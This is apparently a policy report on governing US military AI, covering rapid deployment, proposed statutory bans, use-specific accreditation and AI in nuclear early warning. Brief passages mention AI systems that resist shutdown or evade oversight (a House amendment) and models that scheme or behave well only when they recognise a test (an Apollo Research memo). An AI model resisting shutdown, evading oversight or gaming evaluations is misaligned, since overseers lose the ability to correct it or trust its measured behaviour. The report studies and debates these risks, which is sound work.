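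Hegseth conceded in January that rivals can distil American models but said they cannot replicate America's open research culture. He also pointed to the country's capital markets and two decades of data from military and intelligence operations. Stanley said more categorically in September that the US technology sector is "going to stay ahead."

The operational data is the more convincing part of this reply, because a rival cannot obtain it by questioning a public chatbot. But Hegseth himself complained that much of it sits in separate databases where engineers cannot use it. Having the newest model within 30 days of release gives the Pentagon little lead over a rival that can copy the same model, so the advantage has to come from how the armed forces use it. Kane and Chaudhry likewise argue that in military competition, how broadly a force integrates a capability matters more than being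 first to field the most advanced system. If they are right, training staff and connecting databases would deter rivals more than a 30-day deadline would.

### Whether haste produces weapons that fail

The Pentagon has already tried to field large numbers of drones quickly, through the Biden-era Replicator initiative. DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets and suffered a string of test failures, and credits the Wall Street Journal with exposing the failures. Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would have far more money to spend.

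Language models are harder to test because they do many tasks and change constantly. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but somebody has to test each one on military tasks, and the Pentagon wants to deploy it within a month. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry, who support faster adoption, warn that operators will bypass systems if nobody has worked out how they fail. Rapid adoption would then not strengthen deterrence, because software that troops refuse to use does not help them fight.

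Hegseth answers that the Pentagon used to avoid failure and so never learned. He wants quarterly mock battles in which AI-coordinated swarms can fail early. A drone competition in Michigan in November shows how this can work. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that eight suppliers took part, six of them Ukrainian, and that an American company built its prototype in two and a half weeks. Replicator's test failures fit the same argument, because it is better for a drone to fail on a test range than in combat.

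Quick trials are better at finding faults that show up at once, such as a drone that crashes or misses, than rare faults or ones that look like success. Software that labels a school as a barracks may perform well in a trial if nobody checks the label against the building. During the Iran war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data (NOTUS). Better data might have prevented that strike, and Hegseth's push to open up databases could help. But officers who must approve hundreds of targets a day have less time to notice that a label is old.

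Michael accepts that some AI is too dangerous to release without a pause. In June, concerned about the danger to power grids and hospitals, he said that companies whose models could be used as cyber weapons could give the government 30 days to examine vulnerable systems, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). The same reasoning would support a pause before deploying a model whose errors could kill people.

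### Whether existing accountability is enough

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI still "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Hegseth told the Texas audience that responsible AI means "objectively truthful" systems that the armed forces use securely and within the law.

A commander who orders an unlawful strike remains answerable even if software suggested the target. But accountability mostly operates after the harm, and it deters carelessness only if commanders can foresee the errors. A commander who receives a new, little-tested model every few months may not know which errors to look for. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. If he is right, a lead meant to deter rivals could also make the United States more willing to fight.

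In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an Oxford University comment piece, Rosen criticises the January memorandum for pushing ahead even where safeguards are not fully established. The officials responsible for testing autonomous weapons work for the department that can rewrite the testing rules.

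## The case for binding prohibitions

Supporters of binding prohibitions want a statute or treaty to forbid some military uses of AI, so that no president or defence secretary could lift the ban alone. They include arms control and humanitarian organisations, civil liberties groups and members of Congress. Many accept military AI in general. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, would ban three uses but also wants the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale", according to her office's one-page summary of her bill, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026).

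Supporters of binding prohibitions argue that some errors are irreversible, that a department under pressure will waive its own policies, that it is harder to hold anyone responsible when nobody can explain a machine's choice, and that laws written before AI permit uses of it that their drafters never imagined.

### Why policy may not be enough

Armed forces often find faults in equipment by using it, but they cannot do that with software that might start a nuclear war. Testing is a poor substitute. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a wrong launch decision less than once in 10,000 alerts, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an error, and no country has recorded a real nuclear missile attack to model them on. Slotkin's office holds that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

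A mistaken air strike is just as final for its victims. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that withdrawing a system fielded too early is not a sufficient safeguard. But people also make fatal mistakes, so irreversibility alone is no reason to keep a machine from a task it does better than they do. Irreversibility is a much stronger reason for a prohibition on AI in nuclear launch, where one error could outweigh any number of small improvements.

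Recent history suggests that executive limits do not last. NSM-25 lasted 20 months, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that it gave agencies broad discretion to waive its safeguards. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote in Congress, according to *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an appeal to the armed services committees by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. This year's Pentagon budget request would also cut the independent testing office's budget by two-thirds, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Leaving the limits to AI companies is no more stable. Rozenshtein (2026) objects in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that the limits then depend on ad hoc negotiation.

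Statutes can be weak too, because Congress can write waivers into them. The defence secretary could personally waive Slotkin's ban on autonomous weapons in writing, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would let senior officials approve "high-consequence" uses. González, a critic quoted in the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, calls it misleading to say that such legislation would prohibit anything, since an enthusiast for military AI like Emil Michael could sign the approval. This criticism goes too far for nuclear launch, which Slotkin would ban outright. But for autonomous weapons, a ban with a waiver is closer to the present directive than the word "ban" implies.

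The premise about responsibility concerns the officer who has to approve a target. According to Human Rights Watch, the officer may be unable to question the software because the model's reasoning is unreadable, the source data is unknown, the manufacturer or the government keeps the details secret, or there is no time to ask. The officer then applies the law of war to a picture of the battlefield that he or she cannot check. Anwar Mhajne also warns, in the April-May 2026 issue of the IISS security journal *Survival*, that AI can make human biases look neutral and so push moral judgement aside.

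The strike on a girls' school in Iran shows how blame can fall on more than one group. The site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker, cited in Small Wars Journal (2026), blames both the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly. The system, Maven, reportedly lets a user go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks. An outdated database entry is easy to explain afterwards, though, so the case is better evidence against speed than against opaque models. A ban on unexplainable software would not have prevented the strike.

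Older law can miss such problems because it covers the tool more than how people use it. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* concludes that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets in Gaza, could in principle pass the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons. The problem is the volume of targets and the pace of the work. The law of war also requires only "feasible" precautions, so a force that sets itself hundreds of targets a day might claim that it had no time for more checks. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use time pressure it created as an excuse. If that is right, existing law already forbids the practice, and a new rule would mainly stop governments from arguing otherwise.

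### Orlando's defence of human disobedience

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in the *Survival* article "Salvific User Error" that human "errors" have prevented nuclear war. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he first sets out the case for automation. A Cold War missile took up to 30 minutes to arrive, but newer weapons could leave leaders as little as three minutes to decide. Some experts therefore want an AI "dead hand", a system that would retaliate even if the attack had cut off the country's leaders. An attacker could then no longer hope to escape retaliation by destroying the command system.

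Orlando answers that deterrence also depends on time, communication and the chance to reconsider, all of which involve people. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who broke procedure in 1983 by not reporting a computer warning of five American missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would be much larger. A machine that followed the procedure would have passed on the false warning. Orlando values the doubt, fear and caution that a designer might want to remove. He also argues that AI copes badly with situations nobody planned for. He would let it analyse intelligence and make systems more reliable, but never decide whether to launch.

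The historical evidence gives only limited support to the conclusion. In Orlando's other main example, an American false alarm in 1960, the radar station corrected its warning before anybody told the president, so nobody had to disobey. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that Petrov knew his warning system was new and relatively untested. His knowledge mattered as well as his willingness to break the rules, and engineers could program a computer to distrust a warning of only five missiles. But they could not list every way a future warning might be wrong, so Orlando's point about unplanned situations is a stronger argument than the anecdotes.

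Hesitation also carries risk. If the 1983 attack had been real, Petrov's decision not to report it would have used up much of the Soviet leadership's time to respond. A state with a secure second-strike capability can accept that delay, but one whose few weapons might not survive a first strike has more reason to automate. Orlando's argument is therefore least persuasive to the governments most tempted by a dead hand.

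Orlando wants governments to urgently discuss a ban on AI launch decisions, but he doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance. He sees an advantage in this doubt, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation might be automatic, with no human conscience to delay it, is less likely to attack. This resembles the "madman theory", the idea that a leader who seems irrational deters better. Yet Orlando also concludes that giving AI the launch decision would bring nuclear states no security benefit. Both claims can be true if suspicion alone deters, since a state could then gain from a rival's fear without automating anything. But a verifiable ban would remove that suspicion and the deterrence it adds.

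### What the proposals would forbid

A ban on using AI for a particular purpose, such as nuclear launch, leaves the same software legal for other work. A ban on a kind of weapon keeps armed forces from fielding it at all. A mandatory procedure permits a use of AI as long as people take certain steps, such as approving each target.

Many proposals combine these. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the bills from Slotkin, Gillibrand and Senator Adam Schiff, and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* gives more detail on Gillibrand's. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association would rely on agreements between nuclear states.

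| Proposal | Banned uses | Banned weapons | Required procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | Nuclear launch; domestic mass surveillance | Lethal autonomous weapons without human authorisation, subject to waiver | Written waiver from the defence secretary |
| Gillibrand's bill | Nuclear launch and targeting; domestic surveillance | Most fully autonomous weapons | Senior approval of "high-consequence actions" |
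| Schiff's bill | Removing people from nuclear decisions; profiling people solely for protected activities | None | A commander with final authority; records of target selection; reviews before fielding and after major changes; protection for whistleblowers |
| Human Rights Watch | AI as the basis for targeting decisions, until safeguards exist | Some autonomous weapons, by treaty | Disclosure of AI's role in the use of force |
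| Americans for Responsible Innovation | None | None | Human approval of each target |
| Kimball | Nuclear use without effective human control | None | Automated "firebreaks" against nuclear escalation; regular reports; independent audits |

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons without banning them.

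The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to act through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. Limits in that annual act have a better chance of passing than a separate bill. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which the think tank published on 22 October 2026, Allison McManus argues for robust guardrails to ensure that the Pentagon protects safety, upholds ethics and meets its legal obligations as it develops AI. These aims reach well beyond nuclear launch. Congress could pursue them only partly through bans, because most military software has lawful uses, and would need procedures for the rest.

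The ban on AI launch decisions has the widest support and would be the easiest to pass, but few officials say they want AI to make those decisions. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats. Kimball partly agrees, since he considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. A president could make the final decision and still choose from options that software had drawn up badly. Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting would address some of this risk, but the Senate committee left it out of its draft defence bill.

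### Whether definitions would last

AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so a ban could soon cover the wrong systems. Human Rights Watch itself warns against defining AI as a single weapon, because military AI usually consists of many connected programs, sensors and data sources. It therefore campaigns separately for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on AI-based targeting.

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by describing a decision instead of a technology. A law allowing only a person to order a nuclear launch would also cover software nobody has invented yet. Legislators can also describe behaviour. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would ban AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human control, including any that have shown they can resist shutdown or evade oversight. The defence secretary would decide which systems pose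 that risk, which keeps the ban up to date but gives discretion back to the department it is supposed to restrain.

"Human approval" needs a definition too. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the person to have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum decision time for autonomous lethal attacks. Auditors could check elapsed time more easily than judgment, though an officer can let 30 seconds pass without thinking. The rule would also need an exception for missile defences, which may have to fire sooner.

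### Whether rivals would follow

A US statute would not bind China or Russia, and a rival may see an advantage in doing what the statute forbids. A War on the Rocks article explains why automating nuclear retaliation is tempting. A leader who threatens to retaliate might back down, but an automated system would not, so automation could make the threat more credible. The article also warns that computers malfunction.

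Supporters of a ban can reply that copying a rival's automation would increase the danger. If Russia automated its launch decisions, an accidental Russian attack would become more likely, and automating American decisions would add a second source of accidents. The United States could still retaliate without automation. Restraint is not purely American either, since Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising nuclear launches (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

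This reply works less well for conventional weapons. An autonomous drone can keep attacking after jamming has cut its radio link, which gives it an advantage over one that needs a pilot. A country that gave up such drones might lose battles if its rivals did not. Slotkin's waiver would let the defence secretary respond to a rival. But the Pentagon already describes AI competition as a wartime race, so the secretary would have a reason to use the waiver from the first day.

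### Whether a ban would cost civilian lives

The most serious objection to a ban is that it might forbid systems that make fewer mistakes than people. Military planners think autonomous weapons could reduce casualties, according to GIGA, a German research institute. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some contexts, so a ban on all nuclear uses could backfire. Human approval also does not always prevent mistakes. Chatham House notes that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop.

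Software with a lower error rate can still endanger more civilians if it also multiplies the number of strikes. Suppose officers working by hand choose 100 targets a day and get 2 per cent wrong. Software that halves the error rate but proposes 1,000 targets a day would raise the number of wrong targets from two to ten. More strikes might also end the war sooner, so a higher daily count does not necessarily mean more civilian harm over the whole war. But the example shows why Human Rights Watch objects to the scale and speed of such targeting as well as its errors.

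The group's moratorium is also narrower than a ban on AI. It covers AI as "the basis for targeting decisions", which would arguably still allow a program that warns a commander about a hospital next to a target. The conditions for lifting it are demanding, though, and include explainability. If the most accurate model's output could not be explained, the moratorium would keep that model out of use even if it saved lives. Researchers would need to compare civilian deaths from similar strikes planned with and without the software to find out how often that happens. The armed forces hold most of the necessary records, and Human Rights Watch wants them to disclose immediately how AI contributes to their use of force and how it affects civilians.

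## The case for permitting what can be tested and controlled

Many former defence officials and technical evaluators would let the armed forces use AI for any lawful task on which they can test and control it. They argue that deterrence and safeguards mostly require the same thing, a system that works as expected. Commanders will not risk an operation on software that fails unpredictably, and software they refuse to use does little to deter rivals.

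Mark Munsell makes this case in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He was chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Munsell calls the trade-off between safety and performance a "false dichotomy", arguing that the most accurate and reliable model also protects its users best. His title refers to a film in which a Soviet captain disables the safety features on his torpedoes, and one of them turns back and destroys his submarine.

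### How reliability could serve deterrence

An unreliable system weakens a defender's capability because it may fail in combat. It also weakens the defender's credibility, since a rival who learns that commanders distrust the system will doubt they would use it.

Allies need to trust each other's systems too. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that a partner's AI model recommended. The officer has to spend some of that time asking a lawyer whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. If the allies had agreed on a standard beforehand, the officer could have used that time to assess the target.

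The reliability of AI probably helps deterrence more by making commanders and allies willing to use it than by impressing rivals directly. Rivals rarely see test results from classified networks, and an erratic weapon might frighten them more than a dependable one. But a rival that fears an accidental attack has less reason to hold back, because restraint may not keep it safe.

### Approving a use instead of a model

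A model that writes good supply reports may be bad at recognising vehicles, so a general safety certificate is little help in judging its fitness for either task. Munsell wants agencies to accredit each model for specific uses, based on error rates measured in realistic conditions. In *From Action Plan to Mission Impact*, a podcast from the intelligence industry association INSA, he describes three checks a model must pass to be approved for a task. Testers score the model's quality, officials decide which tasks that quality is good enough for, and they then judge whether the harm from a mistake would be tolerable.

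Suppose two models search satellite images that contain 100 missile launchers. The first flags 100 objects, 90 of them launchers. The second flags 122 objects, including all 100 launchers. Both score about 0.90 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of launchers found. An analyst who checks every flag would prefer the second model because it finds every launcher. But it would be the worse choice for selecting targets, because 22 of its flags are wrong, compared with 10 for the first. An agency could reasonably accredit the second model for alerting analysts but neither model for selecting targets.

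The podcast's hosts compare accreditation to medicine, where regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Munsell likes the analogy and wants people to keep experimenting with unapproved uses. But doctors can legally prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, so accreditation restrains the armed forces only if they also forbid unapproved uses in operations.

The NGA has tried accreditation on a small scale. NGA (2024) announced a pilot that evaluates how developers built and tested a model, though someone must still decide whether the model suits a given mission. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI Whitworth Says*. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that a year later the agency was inviting companies to submit image-recognition models to a 90-day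 process.

General-purpose models are harder to accredit. Munsell concedes that subjective judgment replaces statistical testing as models become more general and agencies use some models to check others. He would have a general model organise the work and pass each task to a narrow tool that testers have approved for that task. Narrow tools are easier to test, but the general model still chooses which tool to use and what to do with the result.

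A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test, in which case its measured error rate would not show how it behaves in actual use. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research, treats scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, as a sign that the model is neither reliable nor governable. It recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use their existing test procedures to check models for reliability and governability.

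### The British directive

Britain bases its military AI policy on this approach. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, contains no list of acceptable or unacceptable systems. The ministry holds that a system's compliance depends on "how it does it" rather than on what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out responsibly but considers this unlikely for any given idea.

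A project team must first define the conditions in which the AI will work. It then sets performance targets and shows that the AI meets them. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more confident the team must be in that result. The tests must cover realistic rare cases and show that the AI behaves safely when conditions fall outside the defined range. If the AI replaces a person, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before.

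Each use also gets an ethical risk rating, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm that would remain after precautions. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major and severe risks go to department-wide bodies, such as the investment approvals committee, and critical ones to a top civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Once the AI is in service, staff must monitor its performance and check that conditions still match those in which it passed its tests. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until the right officials have reviewed it.

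The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular decision by an AI system, and it relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It directly disagrees with Human Rights Watch, which wants AI to be explainable before armed forces base targeting decisions on it.

The directive is stricter on paper than in practice. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the added risk. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who identified eight areas where the directive is difficult to apply, including evidence management and human-AI interaction. They consider the directive a sound foundation that still lacks methods, guidance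 and organisational capacity.

### NATO's principles and the wording on human involvement

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle commits members to approving AI for particular uses. Each application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and members must test it within them throughout its life. Under the governability principle, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's revised 2024 strategy kept the principles and called for a network of test centres to support faster adoption.

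The American, British and NATO texts describe the human role differently:

| Standard | Wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| British JSP 936 | "meaningful human control", through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Most defence AI, including personnel software |
| NATO principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | All types of AI application |

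The American directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment, but it does not define how much is appropriate. The British ministry asks for meaningful control over a system's operation and effects, which sounds stricter, though "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". NATO's wording emphasises responsibility, and a government could arguably satisfy it by holding a commander accountable for an attack that no person had individually approved.

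An American commander using the drones that hunt for scattered tanks could meet the standard by assessing the area before launching them. A British team would have to state in advance where people exercise control, perhaps through limits on the search area and flight time, and re-examine those limits if the drones were to be used in a town. Both countries might still approve the same attack on open ground. The Cove calls the three formulations "siblings" because they are all based on the same law of war. It also notes that 42 states called for meaningful human control in UN talks in September 2025.

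### The objection that assurance becomes delay

Advocates of speed can point out that the NGA accredited two models in its pilot's first eight months, whereas Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of release. A developer may replace a model before a 90-day review ends.

Requiring approval for each use also multiplies testers' work. Pentagon staff had built 100,000 AI agents with one in-house tool by April 2026, according to AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*. If each agent counted as a separate use, testers could not accredit them all.

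Supporters reply that scrutiny should depend on how much harm an error could do. The British directive exempts common office software when its output carries little risk. Robert Malpass, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told an INSA symposium in April that people may need a different level of trust in AI for war-fighting than for administration, AFCEA reports. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give AI more latitude to sort intelligence but require immediate human approval when it designates or attacks a target. They admit that this takes time but argue that people use the time to judge proportionality and the risk to civilians, judgments they think no current algorithm can make.

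Supporters also argue that unclear rules cause delays. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of many military AI tools partly to uncertainty about testing and assurance. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's core rules for buying software barely cover how to accept AI whose outputs vary, and that programmes have to rely on supplementary guidance. An official without a clear standard may reject a good system or keep asking for more evidence.

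This reply is plausible, but much of its support comes from people who run or design assurance programmes. A better test would compare how long similar systems take to reach routine use with and without accreditation. Even if accreditation saves time on average, a 90-day wait could be too long for urgent equipment such as drone jammers. Supporters of accreditation could accept temporary approval for a jammer at one threatened base without approving it everywhere.

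### The objection that approval legitimises untestable uses

Supporters of bans worry that an approval procedure lets officials permit uses that no test can cover. The British directive is open to this criticism because it assumes that almost any idea can be made acceptable.

The best evidence for the objection comes from testing specialists. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices to see whether they would work for agentic AI, which pursues goals by choosing its own steps and tools. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, including that the system doesn't change after testing. Agentic AI weakens all eight. An agent that remembers earlier tasks changes even if nobody updates it, and two agents can produce plans that are each valid but conflict. The armed forces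 could therefore complete every required test and still not know how the system would behave in combat. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" when it launched Agent Network, its battle-management project, in June 2026.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers could still support narrower claims once their methods mature, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or that its behaviour varies only within set limits between runs. They do not call for a ban, but approval would expire under set conditions, and a named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An army might let an agent propose supply routes in one region for three months, with no access to targeting data, and end the approval early if the supplier changed the model.

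Narrow approvals do not stop errors from passing from one approved use to another. At a December 2025 meeting recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), outside advisers warned that software used before the targeting stage can have an "invisible" but significant influence on later decisions. Supporters offer lighter checks on low-risk uses to avoid delay, but these make such errors more likely to get through. The panel suggested recording where AI had informed smaller decisions and how people had checked it.

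The procedure also depends on officials who are willing to reject systems. Under the British directive, "AI must not be adopted" where the uncertainty of the assurance process itself creates too much risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials enforce such rules unless governments publish how many systems they have rejected, restricted or withdrawn.

### Where this view still needs a ban

Approving military AI separately for each use works only if testers can measure a system's errors and the armed forces can withdraw a faulty system before it does intolerable harm. A system that decided on nuclear launch would meet neither condition, for the reasons that supporters of bans give. Tests and fail-safe reviews can only make the equipment around that decision more dependable.

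Munsell makes an exception for nuclear launch decisions. He writes that however intelligent a future model becomes, "we should never give it keys to the silos". He presents the Biden administration's nuclear ban as Directive 3000.09's standard applied to the most extreme case. But the directive calls only for "appropriate" human judgment, which does not amount to a ban, and Trump cancelled the Biden rules three months after Munsell's article appeared. Upholding his exception therefore requires a separate prohibition on AI launch decisions.

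Testing also cannot justify a use that is harmful because the system works well, such as tracking peaceful protesters. Munsell's principle that good AI is safe AI fails here, so lawmakers who want to prevent such tracking have to prohibit the purpose itself.

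## Whether AI in nuclear warning and planning strengthens deterrence

A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons relies on warnings, intelligence, communications and war plans, and AI is starting to be used in all of these. AI strengthens deterrence if it exposes false alarms or helps a state retaliate after an attack, but it makes war more likely if it leads a rival to fear that its own weapons would not survive a first strike.

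### From the sensor to the president

In a missile attack on the United States, information would reach the president in roughly this order:

1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and radars measure the missile's position, speed and direction, as UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) explains. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.
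2. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines their data. Strategic Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal, is responsible for the integrity of the warning system, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*. The Pentagon plans to buy AI that combines such data.
3. Protected networks carry the warning to the president and any launch order to the forces. The Pentagon is already adding AI to the cyber defence of these networks.
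4. Analysts report where the enemy's other launchers are and what they are doing. The company Rhombus Power uses AI to follow North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*.
5. Planners offer the president options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for leaders.

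In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, writes that leaders may have days or weeks to decide in some scenarios. They have only minutes if they intend to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land.

The most detailed public plan concerns step 2. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the office wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The software must attach a confidence score to each alert. Analysts could check the alerts or supervise the process, but the software must also support "automated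 workflows".

Missile defence needs this speed because an interceptor has to launch in time to hit its target, but a president gains almost nothing from hearing of an attack three seconds sooner. No public evidence shows that the new alerts would feed into nuclear decisions, but missile defence and nuclear warning depend on many of the same sensors, so separating them would take deliberate effort. The office also wants the software to work with degraded data, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that companies will demonstrate it in an unclassified test environment. Those demonstrations can reveal little about how it would handle classified data during an attack.

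### What nuclear commanders have said

Strategic Command's leaders expect AI to help them deter attacks. In October 2024 Cotton said advanced AI and data analytics "improve our deterrence posture", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in June 2026 that AI was letting his staff "accelerate decision loops" beyond the pace of US adversaries, but promised to be "very deliberate" about technology for nuclear forces and to keep a human in the loop.

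In an August speech covered by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving leaders more warning. He said that decision-support and wargaming tools could also model missions quickly, but admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

In the same speech, he warned that rivals could use AI in cyber operations and targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines", according to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026). Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* adds that he linked this to a higher risk of escalation. A Russian or Chinese commander could raise the same concern about America's faster decision-making.

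Other nuclear states have disclosed less. Britain and France promised in 2022, and China in 2024, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that each country closely guards how it is integrating AI into its armed forces. Outsiders can examine the American plans, so they know more about those, but they mostly have to guess how a Russian or Chinese warning centre uses AI.

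### Why false alarms happen

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Its radar beams had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway, according to Nathan Orlando in RTVI. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack less plausible.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov decided not to report a false alarm. Satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the computer had classified it as missile launches. The supposed missiles were within 20 minutes of Soviet territory.

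AI might catch some errors of this kind. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Other software could look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings, which may mean the equipment is broken. Both methods would help an officer who has to explain within minutes why a screen shows an attack.

But the designers of a new sensor do not know everything it will encounter. In 1960, radar designers had no recorded Moon echoes on which to train a model. Comparing data from different kinds of sensor is a more dependable check, because the Moon does not give off the heat of a rocket engine and sunlight on a cloud does not look like a missile on radar. American warning centres already look for confirmation from both satellites and radars. AI can speed up this comparison, but also undermine it if the same software interprets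 both sets of data.

### How much a second alert proves

Suppose a satellite system makes ten million checks, and an attack is under way during 100 of them. If the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other checks, it would produce 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. About 1 per cent of its alerts would be real.

Now suppose a radar with the same error rates checks each alert, and its errors are independent of the satellite's. The radar would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both raised the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be 98 in 108, or about 91 per cent.

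The calculation changes if both send their data to one faulty model. A mistake in the model that turned harmless satellite data into an attack could do the same to the radar data. The radar alert would then add almost nothing. Even a small overlap between their errors does much of the damage:

| Share of the satellite's false alarms that the shared model repeats for the radar | Chance that an attack is real after both alerts |
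|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 per cent | 47% |
| 10 per cent | 9% |
| All | 1% |

An overlap of 1 per cent would be hard to find by testing, since engineers would have to collect thousands of false alarms and see which ones recur. Using two different models would help, but they could still share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

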